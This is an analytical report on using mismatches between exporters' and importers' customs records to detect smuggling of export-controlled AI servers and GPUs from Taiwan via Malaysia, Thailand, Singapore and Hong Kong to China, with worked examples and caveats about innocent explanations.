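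Exchange rates have a smaller effect. Two-way trade between Malaysia and Taiwan in 2024 was worth 176.1 billion ringgit, according to Bernama's *Taiwan-Malaysia Trade Value Hits RM176.10 Bln In 2024, 38.5 Pct Growth* (2025). The Taipei Economic and Cultural Office in Malaysia, Taiwan's representative office, gives the total as about $39.1 billion in *馬來西亞臺商服務手冊* (2025), a handbook for Taiwanese businesses. That implies a rate of 4.50 ringgit to the dollar. At the year's average rate of about 4.57, the total would be $38.5 billion. The difference of $0.6 billion is the price of 1,500 AI servers.

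Taiwan is also hard to find in international databases. It is not a member of the United Nations, and UN Comtrade does not list it as a reporting country. Its trade appears under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"), which in practice means Taiwan. The World Bank's *Other Asia, nes Trade at a Glance* gives the group's 2024 exports as $474,618 million, and World's Top Exports' *Top Asian Export Countries* gives Taiwan's as $474,618.994 million.

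Some websites drop the group. Trading Economics' *Malaysia Imports By Country*, which uses UN Comtrade data for 2025, lists Japan, at $15.5 billion, directly after the United States, at $31.4 billion. World's Top Exports' *Malaysia's Top 10 Imports* puts Taiwan's share of Malaysia's imports at 10%. That is about $34 billion, so Taiwan belongs above both countries. Anyone who relied on the Trading Economics table could conclude that none of Taiwan's exports had arrived.

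### What research on tariff evasion found

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati was the first to use mirror data to estimate fraud, in a 1964 study of Turkey. Importers who pay duty as a percentage of declared value save money by declaring less, so the value in a country's import records falls below the value in its suppliers' export records.

A shortfall alone is weak evidence because honest records often disagree. In 2004, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used a better test, comparing Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The shortfall was larger for products that China taxed more heavily, by about 3% for each extra percentage point of tax. Late shipments and currency conversion errors would not be expected to vary with tax rates, so this pattern is much better evidence of evasion than the size of any one gap.

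The gap was also larger where closely related products carried lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as the lower-taxed product. The economist Beata Javorcik later studied 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1996 and 2008 and so had to accept its rules for valuing imports. After a country joined, its importers under-declared values less, but where tariffs had gone up they under-declared quantities instead.

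Nobody can copy Fisman and Wei's test exactly for AI chips. The test compares products with different degrees of restriction, but an H100 server, which needs a licence for China, shares a customs code with gaming PCs, which don't. The closest substitute is to look for a change in the gap between exporter and importer records after a rule takes effect.

Customs services began using the method widely only in the past 15 years or so. Reviewing the first decade, Grigoriou and colleagues report that each country's large gaps were in fewer than ten products. These were mostly goods that customs officers already considered risky, such as cooking oil, clothes, motorcycles, phones and cement. When Cameroon tightened controls on some of its suspect products, the gaps for those products shrank. Italian customs used mirror data to find under-declared textiles arriving through Naples from the Far East,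 and the average declared value of textile imports rose nearly fourfold between 2003 and 2012. Tunisian customs recorded imports from Algeria and Libya worth about a third of what those countries recorded exporting to Tunisia, and border surveys supported the finding.

The IMF guide gives more recent results from African countries. The unpaid duties detected by one customs service's auditors doubled between 2020 and 2022, and the service attributes a significant part of the increase to mirror analysis. At another service, audits prompted by mirror gaps brought in 15% of the duties recovered after goods had cleared customs.

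These successes depend on customs officers' powers, which outside analysts lack. An officer who sees a gap can open the individual declarations, find the importer and inspect the goods. Geourjon and colleagues treat a gap as a reason to start that work, and write that only a formal customs check can establish fraud. They also warn that the method is better suited to auditing past shipments than to stopping new ones, because UN Comtrade's data arrive late.

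### The American gap with China after 2018

For many years the United States recorded more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. Freight costs accounted for part of the difference. Another part arose because a Chinese exporter might name Hong Kong as the destination of goods that American customs later listed as Chinese.

The gap reversed soon after the United States began imposing extra tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. It averaged about +14% from 2010 to 2019 and about −3.5% from 2020 onwards, according to *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, a blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The obvious explanation is that American importers declared lower values to save on tariffs, much as Fisman and Wei would predict.

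Stan and colleagues tested that explanation with product-level data. By 2022 more than 93% of product categories carried extra tariffs of 7.5% to 25%. They found signs of possible under-reporting by American importers in 43.4% of products with extra tariffs and 36.5% of products without them. The difference suggests evasion, but it is small, and it leaves most mismatches in products without extra tariffs unexplained. Lamps, shipping containers and telephones, for example, had large gaps. Among products with extra tariffs, one of the largest gaps was in computer storage units, which share a four-digit heading with AI servers.

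The CFR post lists other possible causes, including pandemic disruption to shipping and factories moving out of China, and concludes that mirror data alone can't separate them. Its total gap for 2018 to 2024 is only +1.3%, which hides how the gap changed during those years. Because AI chip rules have changed nearly every year since 2022, an analyst should calculate the gap separately for the periods before and after each rule.

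The post's wider comparison covers nine of China's trading partners but excludes Hong Kong, because re-exports there keep one country's recorded exports from matching the other's recorded imports. Re-exports through Singapore, and to a lesser extent Malaysia, cause the same problem when tracing AI hardware.

### Whether a gap reveals fraud

The figures for untaxed goods give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. Suppose that one product flow in a hundred conceals fraud and that every fraud produces a negative gap. If 36.5% of honest flows also produce one, then 10,000 flows would include 100 fraudulent and about 3,600 honest flows with a negative gap, so only about one flagged flow in 37 would be fraudulent. Requiring a larger gap would reduce the false alarms but also miss small frauds.

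Software can search far more trade flows than a person can, but it faces the same difficulty. In *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) applied several automated tests to UN Comtrade records for 31 aluminium product codes from 2020 to 2024. One test checks whether the first digits of the values follow Benford's law, a pattern common in natural data, where 1 is the most frequent first digit and 9 the least frequent. Another, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that separate from the rest after only a few splits. Bin Ramli also mapped the trade network and used a neural network to look for unusual values.

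Bin Ramli concludes that traders are disguising scrap as finished hardware and inflating its price to more than $160 per kilogram, a sign of money laundering. The paper treats the excess of world exports over world imports as a coordinated effort to avoid monitoring, and treats exports to unspecified destinations as deliberate concealment.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Statistical offices withhold destinations to protect companies' business secrets. A very high price per kilogram can come from a badly estimated weight or a typing error. An isolation forest ranks the oddest records in any dataset, so it will flag some even if every trader is honest.

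Bin Ramli offers SHAP as validation. SHAP measures how much each input contributed to a model's output, and here unusual prices contributed most. That explains why the software flagged a record, but not whether the trader had committed fraud. Testing the software would require a list of shipments that customs officers had inspected, to count how many frauds it found and how many honest traders it flagged. Barbaglia and colleagues at least had the EU's own investigations to compare with their index.

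Almost no such lists exist for AI servers. An automated search of hub trade could still help investigators decide what to examine first, as long as nobody treats its output as a count of diverted chips.

### The different sign that export-control evasion leaves

Analysts who use mirror data to detect customs fraud normally assume the importer is at fault. Geourjon and colleagues attribute any discrepancy to the importing side because they reason that the exporter has little to gain from a false declaration.

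On the second leg of a diversion route, the exporter has the stronger motive to lie. A truthful product code would draw attention to the missing American licence and Malaysian permit, which is presumably why the traders in the October 2026 seizure lied about theirs. The importer in China has less reason to lie, because China normally charges no tariff on computers and a shipment doesn't need an American licence to clear Chinese customs. If the exporter lies and the importer tells the truth, China records more servers arriving than the hub records leaving. This makes the gap positive, whereas tariff evasion typically makes it negative.

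The buyer may still have some reason to lie. China charges 13% value-added tax on imports, or $975,000 on $7.5 million of servers. Registered businesses can usually deduct the tax later, so it gives them less reason to lie than a tariff of the same size would. A buyer might also hide the goods to protect the supplier.

The table shows how each kind of concealment changes the figures in a hypothetical case. Taiwan ships 100 servers to a hub at $250,000 each, $25 million in all, and 30 of them, worth $7.5 million, go on to China. The table ignores freight, assumes that China records imports by the country that last sent the goods, and counts only trade recorded under the product code for servers.

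| How the 30 servers travel | Gap, Taiwan to hub | Gap, hub to China | Value that appears to stay in the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared truthfully throughout | 0 | 0 | $17.5 million |
| Declared as cheap parts on leaving, truthfully on arrival | 0 | +$7.5 million | $25 million |
| Hidden at both ends | 0 | 0 | $25 million |
| Moved in transit, declared truthfully in China | −$7.5 million | +$7.5 million | $17.5 million |
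| Moved in transit, hidden in China | −$7.5 million | 0 | $17.5 million |

If the trader declares the servers as cheap parts when they leave the hub, the hub records no export of servers to compare with China's import. The $7.5 million is then an orphan import, so the log gap can't be calculated and the mismatch shows up only in the dollar gap. If the trader declares each server as a $1,000 part, adding the code for parts to the comparison reduces the dollar gap by just $30,000.

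If smugglers hide the servers from customs in both the hub and China, the two countries' records agree, and $7.5 million of hardware appears to have stayed in the hub when it has gone to China. Matching figures are therefore compatible with both honest trade and smuggling hidden at both ends.

In the transit cases, the Taiwanese exporter believes all 100 servers are for a buyer in the hub, but 30 never clear customs there. Taiwan therefore records $25 million of exports, while the hub records $17.5 million of imports. The same pattern appeared on the routes to Russia, and it is the only one in the table that shows up in the trade between Taiwan and the hub. Looking for it requires no Chinese data.

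China's usual import tables list goods by country of origin, so even truthfully declared re-exports leave gaps. If the 30 servers are declared truthfully, the gap between the hub and China is −$7.5 million and the gap between Taiwan and China is +$7.5 million, a matching pair of the kind the OECD looks for. If the trader disguises the servers as parts, the gap between Taiwan and China is still +$7.5 million, but the hub reports no matching export of servers. An analyst with only origin-based figures should look for Taiwanese servers in China's records that match no hub's reported exports.

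### Taiwan's records beside those of the hubs

There seems to be no published six-digit comparison of Taiwan's exports of AI hardware with the imports from Taiwan that Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand record. Published summaries at the heading level generally give only one side's figures. The table shows the available annual figures, with a dash where a side is missing.

| Hub and year | Goods | Taiwan's reported exports | Hub's reported imports from Taiwan |
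|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2024 | All goods | $19.9 billion | about $24.4 billion |
| Malaysia, 2024 | Computers and parts, probably headings 8471 and 8473 | $4.88 billion | – |
| Singapore, 2023 | Heading 8471 | – | $1.19 billion |
| Thailand, 2023 | Heading 8471 | – | $1.76 billion |
| Thailand, 2024 | Computers and accessories | – | about $3.9 billion |

#### Malaysia

The only two-sided comparison covers all goods. The figure for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia comes from *Taiwan's Top Import Partners*, published by World's Top Exports. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan are the $39.1 billion of two-way trade minus the $14.7 billion that Malaysia reported exporting to Taiwan, according to the International Trade Centre's Trade Map database. The two-way total appears to come from Malaysian records, because its 38.5% growth matches the figure from Malaysia's trade agency. The same subtraction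 for 2023 gives $18.7 billion, close to the $18.4 billion that the World Bank lists for Malaysia's imports from "Other Asia, nes".

In 2024, Malaysia therefore recorded between $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion more in imports from Taiwan than Taiwan recorded in exports to Malaysia, depending on the exchange rate and the allowance for freight. The most likely reason is that Taiwanese goods arrived through Singapore or another distribution centre, which Taiwan would have recorded as their destination. Servers that left Taiwan for Malaysia and never cleared customs there would reduce this gap, but it is large enough that a few hundred million dollars of them could easily go unnoticed.

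The gap may have closed in 2025. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan rose to about $34 billion. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia averaged $2.81 billion a month in September, November and December, an annual rate of $33.7 billion, and were probably higher in the spring, since the "GPU" figure alone reached $2.74 billion in April. The surplus of Malaysia's recorded imports over Taiwan's recorded exports could shrink as server shipments surge because some of the new servers skipped Malaysian customs, or because manufacturers started to ship more goods directly to Malaysia instead of through Singapore. Taiwan's full-year total would show whether the gap closed, and figures by product would help to show why.

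For computers, the available Malaysian figures allow only a crude check. The WTO puts Malaysia's 2024 imports from all countries at $5.5 billion under 8471.50, which covers most complete AI servers, and $4.3 billion under 8473.30, which covers accelerator boards and other parts. The total of $9.8 billion is twice the $4.88 billion of Taiwanese exports in the circulated series. A total smaller than Taiwan's exports would have meant that some of the hardware was missing or recorded under another code. The actual total is large enough to include all of those exports, but it doesn't prove that they arrived.

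#### Thailand and Singapore

Thailand's own records confirm that it received a surge of Taiwanese computers. The National Statistical Office's *Statistical Yearbook Thailand 2025* (2025) shows imports of computers and accessories from Taiwan rising from 3.6 billion baht in 2022 to 62.5 billion in 2023 and 138.1 billion in 2024 (from roughly $100 million to $3.9 billion). Taiwan overtook China as Thailand's main supplier in 2024. At least that much hardware formally entered Thailand, so the surge did not consist only of servers that disappeared in transit. The yearbook doesn't show how much of it later left the country.

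Product codes are a problem in the Thai data. In TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024), which uses UN Comtrade data, Thailand's imports from Taiwan under heading 8471 were worth $1.76 billion in 2023. But Thailand's imports from the whole world under 8471.50 and 8471.80, the two codes in the heading where AI hardware normally belongs, were only $853 million. More than $900 million of the goods from Taiwan must therefore have entered under other codes. Many were probably recorded under 8471.90, which covers magnetic and optical readers and some other data-processing machines. Thailand recorded $1.64 billion of imports under that code, and a sudden rise in demand for barcode scanners is unlikely to explain so large a total.

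If Taiwan's exporters declared these goods under 8471.50 or 8471.80, a six-digit comparison for Thailand would show a large negative gap unrelated to diversion, so a comparison at the four-digit heading is safer.

Singapore's imports under heading 8471 fell 11.3% in 2023 to $8.79 billion, of which $1.19 billion came from Taiwan, according to TrendEconomy. These figures give a baseline for measuring the 2026 jump in Taiwan's exports to Singapore.

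Figures from the Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a free trade-data website, can't fill in the missing Taiwanese column because the site apparently reconciles exporters' and importers' records, as the OECD's balanced dataset does. It puts Taiwan's total exports in 2023 at $509 billion, while Taiwan itself reported $432 billion. For computers, it puts Taiwan's exports that year at $1.94 billion to Thailand and $1.15 billion to Singapore. Compared with the importers' figures, these suggest gaps of −9% and +3%, before any adjustment for freight.

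#### Which goods Taiwan counts as servers

Taiwan publishes a separate figure for servers, but it is too narrow to represent AI hardware. *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2025), a statistical newsletter from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, gives server exports of $10.05 billion in 2023, of which 73.0% went to the United States. Taiwan's total exports under heading 8471 were about $38 billion that year.

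In the first nine months of 2024, Taiwan's server exports reached $15.69 billion, and the share going to the United States rose to 78.9%. That left about $3.3 billion for the rest of the world, an annual rate of $4.4 billion. The circulated series shows $4.88 billion of "GPUs" going to Malaysia alone in 2024, and Thailand recorded $3.9 billion of computers and accessories from Taiwan. Even allowing for faster growth in the last quarter, much of what reached these two countries must have been goods the ministry does not count as servers. These may have included accelerator boards recorded as parts or "other units", or ordinary computer equipment. A comparison that used only Taiwan's server exports would make the hubs appear to import far more than Taiwan had sent.

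The data for a better comparison should now be available for 2025, the year of the Malaysian surge. Malaysia has already reported its imports to UN Comtrade, and Taiwan's database lists its exports by destination. An analyst would add up headings 8471 and 8473 on each side for the whole year, remove about 1% for freight, and see whether Malaysia recorded less than Taiwan. A shortfall of several hundred million dollars in the full-year totals would be worth investigating, especially if Taiwan's exports to Finland or Germany showed no similar gap.

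## Shipments onward to Hong Kong and mainland China

Comparing Taiwan's and Malaysia's records can show whether AI servers reached Malaysia, but not whether they stayed there. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by the research group Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025 together, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect a gap in this direction if traders disguised the servers when they left Malaysia and buyers declared them truthfully on arrival. At $400,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 8,000 eight-GPU servers, or 64,000 chips.

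Estimating how much of this trade is smuggling requires knowing how Hong Kong and China record shipments and whether Chinese importers have any reason to report them honestly.

### Hong Kong's two-sided records

Hong Kong belongs to China but is a separate customs territory and compiles its statistics from its own import and export declarations, as CME Group (2023) explains. The United States, however, has treated the city as part of China in its export controls since Donald Trump's first presidency, so a restricted server needs a licence for Hong Kong as much as for Shanghai. A server that arrives in Hong Kong without a licence has already been diverted, wherever it goes next.

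*Accounting for Discrepancies in Bilateral Trade* (Ferrantino and Wang, 2007) puts re-exports, which are goods made elsewhere, at more than 90% of Hong Kong's exports. The paper also notes that Hong Kong's data record both the origin and the destination of a re-export, while American data record only the destination. *Hong Kong SAR, China Exports*, from CEIC's commercial database, lists monthly re-exports by origin and destination. For example, it shows that Hong Kong sent HK$41.7 million of Australian goods back to Australia in October 2018.

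These pairs of origin and destination allow a calculation that ordinary trade tables don't. Suppose that in one year Hong Kong re-exports $500 million of Taiwanese-made servers to the mainland, while Taiwan records only $100 million of servers going to Hong Kong. If Hong Kong traders add 10% to the price, the servers cost them $500 million ÷ 1.1, or about $455 million. About $355 million of them must then have reached Hong Kong through another place, such as Malaysia or Vietnam, or come from older stock. The calculation requires pairs for individual product codes, and Hong Kong compiles re-exports at the eight-digit level.

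The calculation misses servers that traders have declared as something else and cargo that only changes ships or planes in Hong Kong under a through bill of lading. Ferrantino and Wang note that the city reports this transshipped cargo in tons and re-exports in dollars, so the two figures can't simply be added. Tonnage is also a poor way to look for GPUs, because a ton of accelerator boards, worth $15 million at $15,000 per kilogram, would be too small to notice among the port's other cargo.

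United Nations data list Hong Kong and mainland China as separate traders, so a chip that travels from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, warns that this inflates the UN total for world chip exports, around $800 billion in 2023. Adding Hong Kong's chip imports to China's to estimate Chinese purchases also counts these chips twice.

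### How large the errors are, and how economists correct them

The best-studied case is trade between China and the United States. In 1991 the United States reported importing $20.3 billion of goods from China, while China reported exporting $6.2 billion to the United States. Most of the missing goods had gone through Hong Kong, which Chinese exporters had named as the destination. Once Hong Kong is added to both sides, the gap for 1978 to 1993 averages 4.4%, about what freight and insurance would explain.

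By 2005 that correction was no longer enough. It left a gap of $46 billion, about 20% of the trade, even though Hong Kong was handling a much smaller share of Chinese goods bound for America. Ferrantino and Wang traced much of the remaining gap to direct shipments from Chinese ports and to goods travelling through other countries.

For goods moving towards China, which is the direction that matters for AI chips, Hammer, Jones and Wang (2013), in *Methodology of U.S.-China-Hong Kong Triangular Merchandise Trade Statistic Reconciliation*, set out a fuller procedure:

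1. Add together American exports to China and to Hong Kong.
2. Add together the imports from the United States that China and Hong Kong record.
3. Subtract from the import total the American goods that Hong Kong sent on to the mainland, because both places counted them as imports from the United States.
4. Take the American goods that Hong Kong sent on to third countries out of both totals.
5. Remove freight and insurance from the import figures.

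In 2011, China recorded $18.3 billion more in imports from the United States than the United States recorded in exports to China. After the correction, China and Hong Kong together recorded about $2.0 billion less than the United States did, a difference of 1.5%. The correction worked less well in other years, leaving a shortfall of 9.6% in 2006.

Errors of this size matter because the chip trade through Hong Kong is so large. The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026) reports that the city re-exported $124 billion of chips to the mainland between January and May 2026. An error of 1.5% to 9.6% in those records would amount to about $2 billion to $12 billion. Diverted hardware worth as much as the whole Malaysian gap could pass through Hong Kong without standing out in the chip total. A search limited to the server and accelerator codes would have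 a better chance of detecting it.

Hong Kong's traders also raise the price of goods that pass through the city. Feenstra and Hanson (2002), in *Intermediaries in Entrepôt Trade*, found that from 1988 to 1998 Chinese goods left Hong Kong worth 24% more on average than when they entered, after removing freight and insurance. The markup was larger for specialised products and those whose prices varied more, which fits the idea that buyers pay middlemen to vouch for quality. Hammer and colleagues cite a later estimate of around 10% for American goods going into China.

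Smuggled servers sell at a large markup. In July 2025, Digitimes put the Chinese price of some restricted server systems at $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the standard price. If the importer declares what it paid, the value China records for a server can be about 50% higher than the value Taiwan records for the same machine. Comparing unit counts avoids this problem where both countries publish them.

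### What Chinese customs publishes

China's General Administration of Customs releases monthly imports by eight-digit product code, and its online query tool lets anyone split them by trading partner. Some codes are narrow enough to isolate addressing machines, which print addresses on envelopes. CEIC's *China Electronic Import* puts China's imports of these at $1,351 in January 2026. But the two digits China adds to the international six-digit code don't separate AI servers from other processing units, and its codes for computer parts and processors don't separate out GPUs.

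Customs also publishes imports by the province where the importer is registered, by type of trade and by type of company. CEIC's *China USD* shows Anhui province importing $3.53 billion of goods in February 2026, and CEIC has matching series for the method of trade. An analyst could in principle look for servers entering a province where a large data centre is being built, but would miss any bought through a company registered elsewhere, such as a Shenzhen trading firm buying for a site in Inner Mongolia.

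The sender is harder to identify in Chinese import statistics. Import declarations ask for both the country of origin and the country that dispatched the goods, but the main tables use origin, so two official figures for the same route can differ widely. In 2025 China's imports from Hong Kong rose 72.6%, according to Trading Economics' *China Imports Climb 19.8% YoY* (2026). Hong Kong government figures (2026) show exports to the mainland growing 14.3% by volume and 2.2% by unit value, or about 17% by value. The figures probably differ because China records most goods arriving from Hong Kong under the country that made them. The imports still recorded under Hong Kong are small in total, and that total can rise sharply.

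Chinese customs has data on both the country of origin and the dispatching country of imports. A table that broke down imports by both would make it much easier to distinguish smuggled Taiwanese servers from the Taiwanese computers that China buys openly.

### Whether a Chinese importer would tell the truth

American export controls don't bind a buyer under Chinese law, so buying a restricted server is not in itself an offence there. Digitimes wrote in 2025 that Chinese rules allowed such imports as long as the goods cleared customs and the buyer paid the taxes. Companies also have practical reasons to declare a server honestly, since they need the customs tax receipt to deduct import VAT and papers to put it on their books or borrow against it.

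Some Chinese companies don't hide this hardware from the Chinese state. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The papers filed with Chinese regulators gave the rack's serial number. A second company described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Neither filing proves that anyone declared the hardware correctly at the border.

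Importers now have stronger reasons to lie on customs forms. A 13% tax is still a cost for a buyer who can't deduct it or must wait for the refund. Beijing now discourages and restricts purchases of American AI chips to help its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, though officials often ignore grey-market imports. An importer who writes "Nvidia" on a form is relying on officials to ignore the shipment.

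Being open about the chips can also expose the supplier. Bloomberg's reporters identified Gigabyte as the maker of the Shanghai rack by entering its serial number in a public warranty database. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought the rack, but The Rakyat Post has reported that the company traced it to a Malaysian buyer. Other borrowers have probably noticed this risk. A truthful customs declaration is much less risky than a loan filing because the published customs tables name no companies, but the declaration itself names the foreign seller.

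Honest declarations seem plausible for 2024 and 2025, the years Juniewicz compares, but less plausible from 2026 onwards. If importers have begun to hide servers as well, the gap between China's and Malaysia's records would shrink even though smuggling continued.

### Testing the Malaysian gap

Juniewicz's title fairly describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling. The main uncertainty is what "from Malaysia" means in the Chinese figure. If it means the country of origin, the importers declared these servers as made in Malaysia, and the $3.8 billion should exclude servers made in Taiwan and forwarded through Malaysia, unless someone misdeclared their origin. If it means the country of dispatch, the figure would include those forwarded servers.

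Malaysia does assemble servers. Digitimes reports that Chinese suppliers send components for many server models to contract manufacturers there for final assembly, although it links shipments to Malaysia with the overseas data centres of Chinese cloud companies. If some of the finished servers went to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia would record exports to those places and China would record imports of Malaysian servers. This would produce a positive gap even if every declaration were honest.

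The Hong Kong research suggests how to check. An analyst would start with Malaysia's server exports to China, add those to Hong Kong and Singapore, then subtract the Malaysian servers that stayed in those two places or went elsewhere. If the total came close to $3.8 billion, the smuggling explanation would lose most of its support, though the servers might still have needed a licence. If the gap stayed near $3 billion, the most likely causes would be unrecorded transit or false export declarations, which the traders in the October 2026 seizure used.

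Some of the $3.8 billion may have been permitted hardware, because Chinese companies could buy H20 servers without a licence until April 2025. But an exporter of permitted servers had no obvious reason to leave them out of Malaysia's records, so the mismatch is suspicious whatever the total.

### The latest figures

Few public figures exist for servers shipped onward to Hong Kong and mainland China. The table lists the Malaysian figures alongside those for the broader flows that analysts often quote instead.

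| Flow | Period | Amount or change in value | Whose record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, Malaysia to China | 2024–25 | $3.8 billion | China |
| Servers, Malaysia to China | 2024–25 | $0.6 billion | Malaysia |
| Computers and similar equipment, world to China | 2025 | +18.2% | China |
| All goods, Southeast Asia (ASEAN) to China | 2025 | −1.6% | China |
| All goods, Taiwan to Hong Kong | 2025 | about +20% | Hong Kong |
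| Chips, Hong Kong to mainland China | January–May 2026 | $124 billion | Hong Kong |
| All goods, Vietnam to Hong Kong | October 2026 | +118.6% | Hong Kong |

No one seems to have published comparable totals for servers reaching China from Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam, although anyone could extract them from the Chinese query tool. China's total imports from Southeast Asia fell slightly in 2025, so a large rise in servers from one country can easily go unnoticed in the regional figure.

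Hong Kong's exports in October 2026 rose 65.6% from a year earlier to HK$764.5 billion (nearly US$100 billion), and its exports to the mainland rose 65.4%, according to RTTNews' *Hong Kong Trade Gap Narrows In October* (2026). Imports from South Korea more than tripled. Exports to some markets outside China also grew quickly, with those to Thailand up 117.3% and those to Singapore up 98.9%, according to *香港10月出口同比上升65.6%* (郑, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

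### Separating the lawful trade

Memory accounts for a good deal of this boom. It made up about 15.7% of Hong Kong's total exports in the first five months of 2026, and *AI-Driven Surge Bolsters Hong Kong's Electronics Trade*, from the city's trade promotion body, HKTDC, attributes much of the recent growth to higher prices. Bloomberg's *AI Supercycle Propels China's Trade With 111% Boom in Chip Sales* (2026) reports that China's own chip exports rose 111% by value in May 2026 but only 2% by volume, so the average price roughly doubled. South Korea's chip exports to China more than tripled in the same month. South Korea is the main source of advanced memory, so memory is also the simplest explanation for the surge in Hong Kong's imports from there.

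The Next Web reports that about 40% of the chips passing through Hong Kong come from mainland China and a fifth from Taiwan, followed by Singapore and South Korea. Some of the Chinese chips presumably return to the mainland, so the $124 billion of re-exports overstates what China buys from the rest of the world. The share usually quoted, 52% of China's $239 billion of chip imports, is also a Hong Kong export figure divided by a Chinese import figure, and the two differ in price and coverage.

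The trade from Vietnam is probably mostly legitimate too. Miller describes a growing chip-packaging industry there and a large share of Samsung's phone assembly, and either would increase electronics exports to Hong Kong in a year of rising prices. The route has also carried restricted GPUs. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth only about $13.4 million over three years.

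Permitted AI chips are easier to remove from the figures, at least in theory. An analyst can subtract American foreign exports to China, which should include the H200 and AMD's MI325X, from China's imports of Taiwanese servers and boards. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing made official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, so lawful purchases could be large enough to matter. The analyst can exclude memory chips by not using the total for all chips, but unit value is still the only guide for identifying ordinary servers.

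### Why chipmaking tools are easier to see

China recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking tool imports from Singapore in 2025, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion. Washington had tightened its controls on these tools over the preceding years, so at first sight trade seemed to be moving from the restricted route to an unrestricted one, on a much larger scale than the diversion of AI chips.

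The explanation was local manufacturing. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that American toolmakers had been expanding production in the region to serve customers outside the United States. Lam Research is building up capacity in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore. Because these machines are made there, China's origin-based tables list them under the right country.

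Chipmaking tools are easy to see in customs data for several other reasons. They have their own tariff heading, 8486, which covers machines for making chips and flat panels but no laptops or gaming PCs. The manufacturers sell directly to chip plants, under their own names and mostly within the rules, so neither the seller nor the buyer gains by lying. Each machine is also large, and the maker usually has to install and service it. A smuggled GPU is harder to spot because its origin is Taiwan whichever country it left last, its tariff code also covers millions of cheap products, and its exporter may go to prison if the declaration is accurate.

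Even in this open trade, the customs figures are incomplete. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 fiscal years, while China's imports of tools from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia total about $11 billion. Service contracts, spare parts under other codes and shipments from other countries probably account for much of the difference, so a gap of $8 billion can apparently arise without any smuggling.

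Chipmaking machines could serve as a control group for the servers. If Malaysia's recorded exports of these machines to China roughly match the $3.4 billion that China recorded for 2025, Malaysia's statistics are reliable enough for legitimate goods, and it becomes much harder to find an innocent explanation for a server figure less than a sixth of China's. If Malaysia's records also miss most of the machines, the cause is probably how it counts exports from its free zones, and the server gap is much weaker evidence of smuggling.

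## Weighing imports against re-exports and installed hardware

Malaysia builds AI servers as well as buying them, so its server exports aren't all forwarded Taiwanese machines, and its imports aren't all hardware that stayed. An analyst can allow for both with a balance, much as an accountant would for a warehouse:

unexplained hardware = imports + local output − exports − installed hardware

Local output here means only the value that local factories add to what they import. Each term comes from a different source and is prone to different errors.

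| Term | Where the figure comes from | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | The hub's import records for servers, boards and other units of computers | Ordinary computers share the codes, and disguised or transit goods are missing |
| Local output | Company accounts and industry estimates | Customs doesn't record it, so it is usually a guess |
| Exports | The hub's domestic exports and re-exports under the same codes | Smugglers misdeclare goods, which makes the figure too low |
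| Installed hardware | Site visits, data-centre leases and power use | No government publishes a total |

The unexplained remainder includes servers waiting in warehouses and errors in the other terms, as well as diverted hardware. Disguised shipments to China increase it, while truthfully declared ones reduce it even if they had no licence.

### Why local output matters

Suppose a hub imports 1,000 eight-GPU assemblies at $200,000 each. A local factory adds $60,000 of processors, memory, casing and labour to each, making servers worth $260,000 each. The factory exports 700 of them, local data centres install 200, and 100 disappear.

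| | Dollars | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | $200 million | 8,000 |
| Local output | +$60 million | 0 |
| Exports | −$182 million | −5,600 |
| Installed hardware | −$52 million | −1,600 |
| Unexplained | $26 million | 800 |

An analyst who forgot the $60 million would get −$34 million, as if the hub had shipped out more hardware than it received, and would not notice the missing servers. Counting GPUs instead of dollars avoids this problem because none of the hubs makes GPUs. But customs offices publish dollar values, so the analyst has to guess what each GPU cost.

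### Servers built in Malaysia

Malaysia's server factories are large. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, began assembling racks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). The American company Supermicro started shipping from Johor at the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month. Lim (2025), in *Malaysia's AI darling NationGate sees shares tumble after it got raided*, calls NationGate, in Penang, Nvidia's only manufacturing partner in Southeast Asia.

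A rack with four eight-GPU servers at $250,000 each would be worth $1 million. If Supermicro filled its whole capacity with such racks, it would ship $5 billion worth a month, nearly twice the $2.74 billion of "GPUs" that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in April 2025, the record month. Many of its racks are presumably ordinary, but a few factories could still have exported a good part of the goods imported in the spring surge.

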